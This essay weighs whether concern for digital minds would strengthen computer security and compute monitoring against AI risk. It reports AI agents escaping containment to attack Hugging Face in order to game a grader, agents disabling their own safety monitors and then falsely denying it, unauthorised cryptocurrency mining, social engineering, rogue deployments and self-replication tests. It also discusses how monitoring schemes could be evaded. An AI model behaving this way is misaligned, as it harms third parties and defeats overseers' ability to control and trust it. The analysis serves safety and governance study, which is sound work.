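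Concern might also come before the technology. Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, a few years after the birth of Dolly the sheep and before anyone had cloned a human being. A convincing emulation of a mouse might frighten people about human emulation in the same way. But the cloning ban imposed little burden, because no large industry depended on cloning people and enforcement didn't require inspecting what ordinary businesses were already doing. A legislature worried about emulated people could likewise forbid anyone to create them, which would be far simpler than policing every computer that might house them but would do nothing about AI.

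### Concern for AI systems themselves

If emulations come too late, people might still demand protection for AI systems. This would help the argument in one respect, because the protected systems would run in the same data centres as the dangerous ones, and some systems might be both protected and dangerous. An inspector checking on an AI system's welfare would need no extra authority to visit an AI company.

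By 2025 Anthropic had started a research programme on model welfare and published a welfare assessment with one of its models. In August of that year it let some versions of Claude end conversations with persistently abusive users. According to *Futures with Digital Minds*, no other leading AI company had publicly acknowledged that its work might produce digital minds, and no government had a plan for the possibility. Anthropic's measures are voluntary and apply to its own models. They give nobody outside the company a right to inspect computers, so they would not amount to a system of inspection even if every competitor copied them.

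American legislators have shown more interest in denying AI systems legal status than in protecting them. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems non-sentient. These laws don't rule out welfare rules, since animals aren't legal persons either and cruelty to them is a crime. But a state that has declared AI systems non-sentient would find it awkward to inspect computers for the sake of those systems' welfare.

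Public opinion may change once AI systems with a better claim to consciousness exist. *Futures with Digital Minds* asked respondents to suppose that someone had built the first digital mind by machine learning in 2040 or earlier. They expected that within ten years a substantial part of the public would believe that digital minds existed, and that there might be moderate support for protecting digital minds from harm but little for giving them full civil rights. Respondents were divided over whether the issue would become politically important. They also expected the public to badly underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or flourish.

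Ten years is a long time compared with how quickly respondents thought the population of digital minds could grow. The median estimate was that digital minds would have the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. The computers used to train a model could then run copies of it, just as a new version of ChatGPT becomes available to hundreds of millions of people at once. A minority expected much slower growth, over centuries in some cases. If the median is right, digital minds would be in use throughout the economy well before most voters had decided whether to protect them.

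Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. These figures can't be compared directly with the survey's 20% chance of even one by 2030, because he is counting something different. He includes systems that feel nothing, as long as they show several of five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to act in a complicated environment, the capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence. If one model acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, he counts a hundred minds, because he wants to measure the number of such relationships.

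Shiller predicts the demand for digital minds for each use, and separately projects how many AI chips there will be and what share of them might run digital minds. Comparing the two suggests that people's willingness to use digital minds will limit their number more than the supply of chips will. His 95% confidence interval for the number covers several orders of magnitude, and he considers projections much beyond 2030 increasingly uncertain. In his median projection, most digital minds are virtual friends, personal secretaries or game characters, and they run on servers rather than in robots.

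Hundreds of millions of people with virtual friends could be a powerful political constituency, and Shiller suggests that virtual friends may act as ambassadors for AI minds. But these people may not want inspection. Somebody who confides in a virtual friend every evening would presumably want the company to keep it running and leave its personality alone, and would be horrified if an official read their conversations. People who enjoy tormenting game characters would also have a reason to keep officials out, though a different one.

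People also have an incentive to believe that the systems they use feel nothing. Bradley and Saad point out that nobody yet profits from emulations, so it is easier to think impartially about how to treat them than about how to treat AI systems that may arrive within a few years. That impartiality might not last. In their story, by 2080 scientific evidence strongly suggests that emulations are conscious, but most of the public ignores or rejects it, partly because emulations promise to be useful. They compare this to how people have long dismissed animal consciousness.

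### What happened with farm animals

Farm animals are a useful comparison because very few people doubt that they can suffer, and much of the suffering happens out of sight on private property. The United States has had federal inspectors in its slaughterhouses for more than a century, originally to protect consumers rather than animals. Congress passed the Federal Meat Inspection Act in 1906 after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* made the public afraid of what was in its meat. It passed no humane slaughter law until 1958, and meat inspectors could not stop a slaughter line over cruelty until 1978. The humane slaughter law still doesn't cover chickens, which make up the great majority of land animals killed for food, and no federal law sets general welfare standards for how animals live on farms.

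Inspectors were first brought in because people feared for their own health, and concern for animals later added to the inspectors' duties. If the same happens with digital minds, fear of AI will bring inspectors into data centres decades before anyone there checks on their welfare.

The European Union is a partial counterexample. A 1998 directive set welfare rules for farm animals and required member states to inspect farms for compliance. So concern for others can lead governments to inspect private businesses, even when the businesses are important and the victims can't vote. But by then Europe had farmed animals intensively for decades. A similar delay after the first digital minds would be far too long on any of the faster AI timelines.

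Digital minds might win public concern faster than chickens have, because they could ask for it. Most respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* expected a sizeable number of digital minds to say, unprompted, that they were conscious or deserved legal protection. But companies already train AI systems in how to talk about themselves, and voters would know this, so a chatbot's plea for protection might persuade fewer people than the same words from an emulation of someone's late husband.

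### What the concern would add

Suppose that secured and policed computers did appear in time. Concern for digital people would deserve credit only for making them more likely than they would have been anyway. The benefit can be written as a formula:

difference made = (chance of the infrastructure with the concern − chance without it) × (reduction in risk the infrastructure brings)

"Infrastructure" here means the security and monitoring together, and both chances in the formula refer to having it before the dangerous AI arrives. The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that fear of AI, espionage and crime will produce the infrastructure in time, that concern for digital people raises this to 35%, and that the infrastructure would remove a fifth of the risk from advanced AI. The concern then removes (0.35 − 0.30) × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%,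 of the risk. If the original chance of catastrophe was 10%, it falls to 9.9%.

Leaving out the second term and multiplying 35% by a fifth gives 7%, which is seven times the benefit that digital people actually brought about.

Concern for digital people would probably add very little to the security that would exist anyway. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model doesn't want a competitor to get it for free, and its government doesn't want a foreign intelligence service to have it at all. These motives already exist and grow as the models become more valuable. Digital people would add a moral reason to guard the same machines, but much of the work would be done or under way before they arrived. The concern could still improve security on computers that hold nothing else worth stealing, but developers are unlikely to be building the most dangerous AI on those.

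There is more room to improve monitoring, because commercial self-interest doesn't lead companies to accept it. Few would volunteer to show an outsider what their computers are doing, and a government worried about espionage may prefer that no outsider finds out. A new group demanding access might therefore change the outcome, but it would have to overcome the opposition that had defeated everyone else, and much of the public would doubt its cause.

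The two chances in the formula are also connected. Monitoring is likely with or without digital people if society is terrified of AI, and unlikely either way if society takes little interest in how computers are used. The concern makes the most difference when the decision is close, for example when a legislature is a few votes short of requiring inspections and supporters of digital minds can supply the missing votes. That could happen well before any digital person exists, if enough voters believe that one soon will. Slow AI progress would make it more likely by giving the campaigns for AI safety and for digital minds more time to find each other and agree on what inspectors should look for.

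## Which AI dangers would better security stop?

If concern for digital people did improve computer security, the benefit for AI safety would depend on whether the new defences kept out outside thieves, disloyal employees, misaligned AIs or the machines' owners. Security here includes a company's monitoring of its own machines, because only the company learns anything from it.

### The outside thief

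Guarding a file of model weights is much like guarding a digital person's file. A thief needs only one copy, nobody can get that copy back, and the original stays in place, so the theft may go unnoticed.

The usual yardstick for this kind of protection comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, and proposed five security levels. A developer reaches a level when it could probably stop attackers of a certain strength:

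- **Level 1:** an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000.
- **Level 2:** a competent professional with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- **Level 3:** a criminal syndicate, or a team of about ten experts with several months and up to $1 million. This level should also stop many insiders.
- **Level 4:** an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service, with about a hundred specialists, a year and up to $10 million.
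- **Level 5:** a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 was out of reach in 2024 and would require help from national security agencies.

Many of the measures they recommend are simple to describe. A developer should keep few copies of the weights, let few people near them and allow programs to use them only through a narrow, well-tested interface. It can also limit how fast data leaves the building. A file of two terabytes, for example, would take about 23 days to get out through a connection limited to one megabyte a second, which gives the guards time to notice. An emulation might be easier still to guard this way. A human brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, and at one byte for each of them the file would take more than three years to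 leave. (The same limit would also make it very hard for the person to move house.)

In May 2025, Anthropic announced a limit on outgoing data, one of more than a hundred security controls it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It aimed these controls mainly at non-state attackers, and its policy left sophisticated insiders out of scope.

By December 2026 the leading developers had apparently reached about the middle of RAND's scale. *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, a Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah, reports that two unnamed people told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify this, and neither company immediately responded. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) covers the same Financial Times report but puts both companies below level 3. If either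 account is right, the companies could not count on stopping a foreign intelligence service that seriously wanted their model weights.

Defences built to protect digital people from kidnappers might be no better than the ones AI companies already have. The most likely kidnappers are criminals and sadists, and level 3 would stop most of them. But the thieves who most worry AI developers work for states, and stopping them takes level 4 or 5. The defences would need to be stronger if digital people became so valuable that states tried to steal them, as Bostrom and Shulman imagine, but that would require a large digital economy.

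Stopping theft also achieves less when others can build something equally dangerous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes a break-in by the company's own AI agents, predicts that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. Nobody needs to steal a model whose developer has published the weights. If a model is secret, good security delays a thief only until another developer catches up, which may take just months. A criminal who can pay to use a model through an ordinary account may not bother to steal it.

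### The insider

An insider uses a system for purposes other than the ones they were given access for. A technician who maintains the servers could copy an AI's weights, or a digital person running on them, while appearing to do routine work. The traditional remedy is to require a second person to approve anything sensitive, but this takes so much skilled staff time that companies can do it for only a small share of employees' work.

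According to Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, AI could make this kind of supervision cheap enough to apply to everything. An AI would read each command an employee typed, along with its context, and block or report suspicious ones. For some jobs, it would replace the employee's access. A technician would describe the task in plain English and the AI would write the commands, which makes it harder to hide something harmful in them. AI could also write the long, detailed lists of permissions that people find too tedious to write, and investigate every odd event on the network.

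These measures would also hamper many outsiders, because most of them have to impersonate an insider before they can steal anything. A spy might find wording that fools the AI supervisor, perhaps by practising at home on public models. But the supervisor doesn't have to withstand many attempts if the company catches and dismisses the spy after the first. Redwood Research is very unsure how much the overall risk would fall, and says AI companies weren't planning such measures at the time.

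The proposal also assumes an AI supervisor that isn't working against the company. Two events at OpenAI in October 2026, reported in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), cast some doubt on this. On 3 October an agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat application switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. On several other occasions, according to OpenAI, agents had started programs without the usual monitoring. The company did not yet know whether they were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

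Either explanation is a problem for a company that wants to use AI to monitor its staff. If an innocent instruction about chat messages can stop the AI from raising alarms, a dishonest employee could presumably do the same deliberately.

Supervision also does little to stop the senior people who decide what the supervisor permits. Several would have to agree before anything dangerous happened, but if they did, the company's defences would protect them.

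### The AI system itself

A misaligned AI that escapes its developer's control still needs somebody's chips, with enough memory, to run each copy of itself. Eckersley and Sandberg's condition for safe emulation was that owners could reliably keep others from using their processors. If owners could do that, an escaped AI could not multiply by seizing machines. It would have to rent them or persuade somebody to run it.

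The defences needn't be perfect, for the same reason that a vaccine needn't protect everybody to end an epidemic. Let R be the number of new machines that each copy captures, on average, before defenders remove it. Then:

copies after n rounds = copies at the start × Rⁿ

Starting from 100 copies, an R of 1.5 gives almost 5,800 copies after ten rounds, while an R of 0.8 gives 11. Stronger security reduces R by making machines harder to capture, and quicker detection reduces it by giving each copy less time to spread. If R stays below 1, the outbreak dies out even though some attacks still succeed.

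The clearest way protecting digital people could make AI safer is by making it harder for an escaped AI to copy itself onto other computers. A host that stops strangers from running copies of kidnapped people on its processors also stops an escaped AI from using those processors, without needing to tell the two apart. However, a few copies of an AI might do serious harm without multiplying further, and an AI with money can rent chips like any other customer without breaching security.

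*RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether AI systems could do what replication requires. It divided this into 20 groups of tasks, such as getting hold of weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups, or nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers and copy weights out of a poorly guarded system, but struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

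The institute ran these tests in simplified, controlled settings and thought the models were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world. Completing all the tasks in sequence is also much harder than doing well on each one separately. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four only about 13% of the time, unless it could retry the ones it failed. But the tested models are older than those behind the incidents of 2026.

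An AI might not need to escape if it could run secretly on its developer's computers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calls this a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR also drew on an exercise inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester there spent three weeks imagining he was an evil Claude and working out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught.

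METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, but could not have made them very hard to find and remove. It expected such deployments to become much harder to remove in the following months. Its findings are more likely to be too favorable to the companies than too harsh, because companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without anyone outside knowing, and because METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant.

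At least one AI has reportedly already tried to divert processor time. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* says that researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noted in December 2025 that it had made unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency. Mining uses processor time to earn money, which can be used to rent more processors.

### The incidents of 2026

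In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards for the test. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol contributed. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 10 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

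*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the program that marked their work. They broke in mainly to find clues about how that program worked, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task and unethical.

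The agents' effort was pointless, because the marking program didn't make the check they were trying to get round. They started taking over computers to cheat on an exam, so an AI can do this without any ambition to take over the world.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own machines, and by 19 July some had full administrator access to a research cluster. An administrator can usually read or alter whatever runs on a cluster, so the agents could probably have done this to any digital people there. Hindustan Times quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that the agents took control of "a large part of OpenAI as well". That goes further than OpenAI's own account, but losing control of even one cluster to agents it was testing is a serious failure of containment.

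Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, a team at the company saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the same kind of evaluation, and those on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. They shut it down and fixed some of the weaknesses, and testing resumed two days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before an alert finally led OpenAI to its own agents.

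Stronger containment might have kept the agents in, and OpenAI now recommends several independent layers of control so that no single failure lets an attacker through. But in June the alarm worked, and people decided to carry on. A society that took the safety of digital people seriously might train its staff to be more cautious, which would help more in a case like this than another security measure.

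The attack faded partly because the agents ran out of processor time. By the morning of 12 July many of their test runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had also failed to find much that would help them trick the marking program. OpenAI later shut down the remaining workloads, which it could do because the models were still running on its own chips. Agents with stolen chips could have carried on. The incident therefore supports the case for enforceable control of processor time, although these agents weren't trying to set themselves up elsewhere.

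OpenAI's public models operate under more restraint. According to the company's own later findings, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and a hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would still leave seven.

According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Anthropic, Google and Meta also had incidents, but traced theirs to tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed four between July and September. Hindustan Times reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 read a person's private information on an outside system after failing to abort. Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records there. An internal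 research model compromised unrelated accounts before stopping, and Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

In these cases no barrier was in place, so they are poor evidence about whether a model could break through one. Better security would still have helped, for instance by making isolation the default so that a forgotten setting couldn't expose anyone. The harm also extended beyond a few test targets. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security or otherwise affected them.

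Since October the disclosures have been about smaller events inside OpenAI. Besides the agents that disabled monitoring, the company described an agent on 18 November that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them or sent an email. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British institute that counts reported incidents, recorded 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Some of that increase may be due to people reporting incidents more readily.

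OpenAI tightened its security considerably in response to what happened in July and to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It moved the weights of the models involved into restricted storage and removed copies from where researchers had kept them, which suggests that too many people had access. It began to require its strictest safeguards for all work with Astra models or on hacking, and left a significant number of jobs paused until it could move them to better-protected machines. Strict security can therefore slow a developer down, at least for a while, which someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might count as a benefit.

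### Will AI favour attackers or defenders?

Security improvements made today may not last if AI makes attacks much cheaper. Defenders might keep up, partly because they can attack their own systems first. A company has its own source code, and a capable AI could search it for flaws, write repairs and test them before an outsider found the same flaws. A program has a limited number of flaws, and once one is repaired, no future attacker can use it. Since July, OpenAI has used its models to look for vulnerabilities in its critical infrastructure, and it advises other organisations to have AI agents test their defences continuously. The cheap supervision of staff that Redwood Research describes would also help, by catching attackers who don't need a flaw in the software.

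Attackers, however, need only one gap, and AI makes them more patient and better coordinated. OpenAI warns organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction. Agents can try many routes at once, share what they learn and combine weaknesses that look harmless separately. Defenders also have to install each fix on every machine. In July the agents found previously unknown flaws, but they also exploited a publicly known one that OpenAI had not yet fixed on the affected machine.

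Fixing software does not stop an AI from manipulating people into helping it. Hindustan Times reports that in August the UK AI Security Institute found models resorting to this tactic, known as social engineering. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute recorded, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

AI might weaken the cryptography that computer security depends on. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah. In a joint statement, the agency and other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Confidential computing and attestation depend on cryptography, and so would most plans for protecting a digital person in transit. New encryption methods may withstand these discoveries, but operators would have to install them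 on every important system.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that engineers have known most of the techniques for building very secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. The obstacle is getting such systems installed, because a computer industry worth trillions of dollars has been built on less secure ones and hardly anyone wants to start again. They don't expect a disaster to change this, because frightened organisations would probably spend even more on the familiar methods that had just failed. They prefer to replace systems gradually, just as building codes require owners to reinforce a house against earthquakes whenever they renovate it.

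AI could weaken this objection by making it much cheaper to rewrite old software. For now, attackers seem to have the advantage, at least against organisations that don't expect them. Over a longer period, a rich company with a few large sites has a good chance of getting ahead of them, because it can afford the best AI and can replace its machines. The owners of a billion neglected devices probably can't do either. But relatively few of those devices have the powerful, high-memory chips that the most capable models need, which limits how much they would help an AI trying to multiply.

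Peterson and colleagues also claim that a world safe against AGI would already be safe against cyberattack, because a hostile AGI could do anything to a computer that a human hacker can. They expect that knowledge of how to build AGI will spread quickly and that some people will release unconfined AGIs. Only rules enforced by other systems would then restrain those AGIs, and that enforcement would be no more reliable than the computers it ran on.

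Safety requires secure computers in one important case, when hostile AGIs are already at large. A world where human hackers thrive could still be safe if nobody had built an AGI or if every AGI was well behaved. Secure computers also wouldn't guarantee safety, because a hostile AGI could still bribe people, deceive them or help them make weapons. A society that secured its computers for the sake of digital people would therefore have only part of the protection it needs against hostile AGIs.

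### The owner

None of this applies to the owner, who already has permission to use the machine. For example, OpenAI chose to run its July tests with safeguards turned off, which it was entitled to do.

| Adversary | What security protects | How | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside thief | Weights and digital people's files | Few copies, narrow access, limits on outgoing data | Well-funded states; models that are public or that rivals can match |
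| Insider | The same files, and control of the machines | Shared approval, narrow permissions, AI supervision | Colluding leaders; AI supervisors that are unreliable |
| AI system | Processor time, and whatever else runs on the machines | Isolation, independent layers of control, quick detection | New flaws, ignored alarms, manipulated staff, rented chips |
| Owner | Nothing | – | Leaves the owner's freedom intact |

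## What would monitoring of large computers reveal?

An outside monitor can already find the largest AI data centres and estimate how heavily they are used. To learn what they compute, the monitor needs either the owner's cooperation or hardware that engineers have not yet made trustworthy. Even a monitor who knows what a computer is running has to judge whether the computation is dangerous or cruel. Inspectors looking for mistreated digital minds would visit many of the same buildings as inspectors looking for dangerous AI, but they might not notice dangerous AI there.

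### What an outsider can learn

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues work out how one state could check that another was following rules on AI. The owners of large computers would first declare what machines they have and what they use them for. The monitor would then have to establish four things:

- The owner really did the declared work.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
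- The declared computers did no other large job.
- The owner has no large computers that it failed to declare.

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest part.

Chips are the easiest thing to track because so few companies can make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. A register that followed each chip from the factory to its buyer would show how many chips each buyer owned and where they were. It wouldn't show what the chips were doing, and it would start with large gaps because companies already own millions of unregistered chips.

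Without a register, monitors have to look for buildings. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with the power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one a tenth that size. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. An owner might try building underground or under water, but Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build an underwater data centre. Someone who works for one of those companies might also reveal the project.

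Power use shows how hard the chips are working. Its pattern may also reveal whether a cluster is training a model or serving customers, though not what the model is for. More ambitiously, monitors could compare the readings with the jobs the owner has declared. If those jobs seem unusually slow or use more electricity than they should, the owner may be running something else alongside them.

This comparison always has some margin of error, and at a large site even a small margin leaves room for a lot of undeclared computing. If monitors could account for the computing at New Carlisle to within 5%, an undeclared job using the equivalent of 41,000 H100s could go unnoticed. If one H100 can run two human minds, as the best guess for the brain's computing speed implies, that job could run about 82,000 digital people.

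Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many, for how long and at what price. These records put an upper limit on how much computing a customer has done, so they can show that the customer could have trained a large model, but not whether it did. A customer can also spread the work over several accounts or companies so that no single set of records looks unusual. Still, a cloud company is likely to notice a violation on its own machines before a foreign monitor does, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring it to report what it finds. Failing to report a violation it had found would be evidence of complicity.

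The traffic between chips is more informative. With current methods, chips that are training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that are running one. A monitor could attach devices to the cables, record a random sample of the traffic and check it against the declared job. These devices could be added to existing clusters, but devices that recorded all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the most advanced equipment in the data center. Neither kind would be useful against encrypted traffic unless the owner handed over the key.

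Chips can provide the best evidence of what they have done by signing records of the code they run, which is called attestation. But attestation is enough for monitoring only if the owner can't delete these records or stop the chip from making them. This requires secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with any system software except an approved version. The monitor could then learn exactly which code ran, without having to infer it from heat or electricity use.

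Owners have plenty of time and privacy to attack their own chips. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official security rating. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and secure start-up. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

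People can also reveal what a computer is doing. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If a forbidden project had a team that large, any member could report it or give it away in an interview. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by using a small, loyal team, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

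On-site inspectors can count the chips, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and question the staff. They can also make sure the cameras and seals are intact. But a server looks the same whatever it is running, so inspectors still depend on logs and tests to find out what it is computing.

Inspections, interviews and protection for whistleblowers could start soon, since they have already been used to enforce other laws and treaties. Parts of the technical approach also exist. In a pilot scheme with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing the model or the tests. But Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, cheats could get round both the chips' own records and the external sensors. Encouragingly, they consulted 18 experts and outlined a plausible defence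 against every way they found to cheat their main methods, but nobody has built most of these defences or tried to break them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still lists as an open research question how governments could monitor the computers they already know about.

### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

An early proposal showed how a monitor might check very few chips and still catch a large training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which takes its name from a 2022 language model, designed a system with five steps:

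1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly stops it and saves the piece of the neural network in its memory. The timing has to be random, or the owner could swap in innocent weights just beforehand. The chip also computes a short fingerprint of the snapshot and stores it where the owner can't change it.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, consisting of the data in order, the settings and copies of the whole model at intervals.
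3. Inspectors choose chips at random from an international directory, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the owner has to produce a transcript that explains it. The inspectors test the transcript by repeating a few short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust. They start from one saved copy of the model, feed in the listed data and see whether they get something very close to the next copy. An exact match is too much to ask, because tiny hardware errors make every run slightly different.
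5. If the transcript is genuine, the inspectors can use it to check how much computing the run took, whether the data included anything forbidden and how well the finished model does on tests.

Repeating an entire training run would take as much computation as the original. Repeating random stretches would take much less, and the owner can't know in advance which ones the inspectors will choose.

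The number of chips to inspect depends mainly on what share of them took part in the run. Let q be the share of chips holding an incriminating snapshot. The chance that s randomly chosen chips all miss it is (1 − q)ˢ, so to catch the run with probability p:

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month. If a run uses 1% of an owner's chips for that month, the chance q that a randomly chosen chip has a snapshot of the run is about 0.0095, and inspectors need to check 242 chips to have a 90% chance of catching it. If the run uses 10% of the chips, they need to check only 24. The total number of chips barely matters, just as an opinion poll doesn't need many more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

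Shavit imagined a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who then worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants.

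But nobody knew how to detect every false transcript, and researchers had already fooled the method Shavit was adapting. His version has to withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the real transcript and might be willing to spend more on a fake than the original run cost. One defence is to make the owner commit to the data and settings before training begins, when nobody can know what the snapshots will look like. That doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces much of its own training data by trying things out.

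AI chips can also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit had no simple way to tell it apart from training. Until somebody found one, he would have exempted some chips from the snapshots, so the system could rule out forbidden training only on the rest. He also accepted that an outside observer can't tell a beneficial model from a criminal one without examining the code and data, or what the finished model can do.

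The scheme would be a poor way to find digital people. Emulations need no training, so they would have no transcripts. A snapshot might capture part of an emulation, but the inspectors would then have part of a person's mind.

### The MIRI researchers' agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a complete draft treaty. They fear that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building it, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would organise the checks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

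The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the estimated compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would see the code and data beforehand. These runs could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if its behaviour was worrying. Further training of older models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

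A second set of rules covers the chips. Any connected group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and register every chip. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and owners couldn't destroy even broken ones without supervision. Companies could keep their large data centres where they were, while owners of smaller clusters might have to send them to a larger site and use them remotely.

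Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 chips to fit the limits on training. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. New Carlisle would reach 10^24 in about ten minutes at its full theoretical rate. This is why large sites need continuous inspection and a small cluster might not.

The draft would ban some AI research because better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would need only about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, and 16 H100s could train it in nine days.

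At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, power and network measurements, the chips' own records, and reruns of declared jobs. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, which would let the chips run models but make large-scale training impractical. If the technical body still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This rule is sensible while the technology is unfinished, because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the owner. Scher and colleagues thought that secure monitoring by the chips themselves was two to five years away, and that inspectors would need physical access until then.

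Countries could also ask for an inspection of a suspicious site elsewhere. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve every visit unanimously, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. Refusing would look suspicious, and both countries would be running their own intelligence operations, but the veto would still leave a large gap in the treaty's provisions on secret sites.

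Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. When they drafted the treaty, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models were capable enough for this to matter much. Since then, the agents that broke into Hugging Face have shown that a model can do serious damage while simply running.

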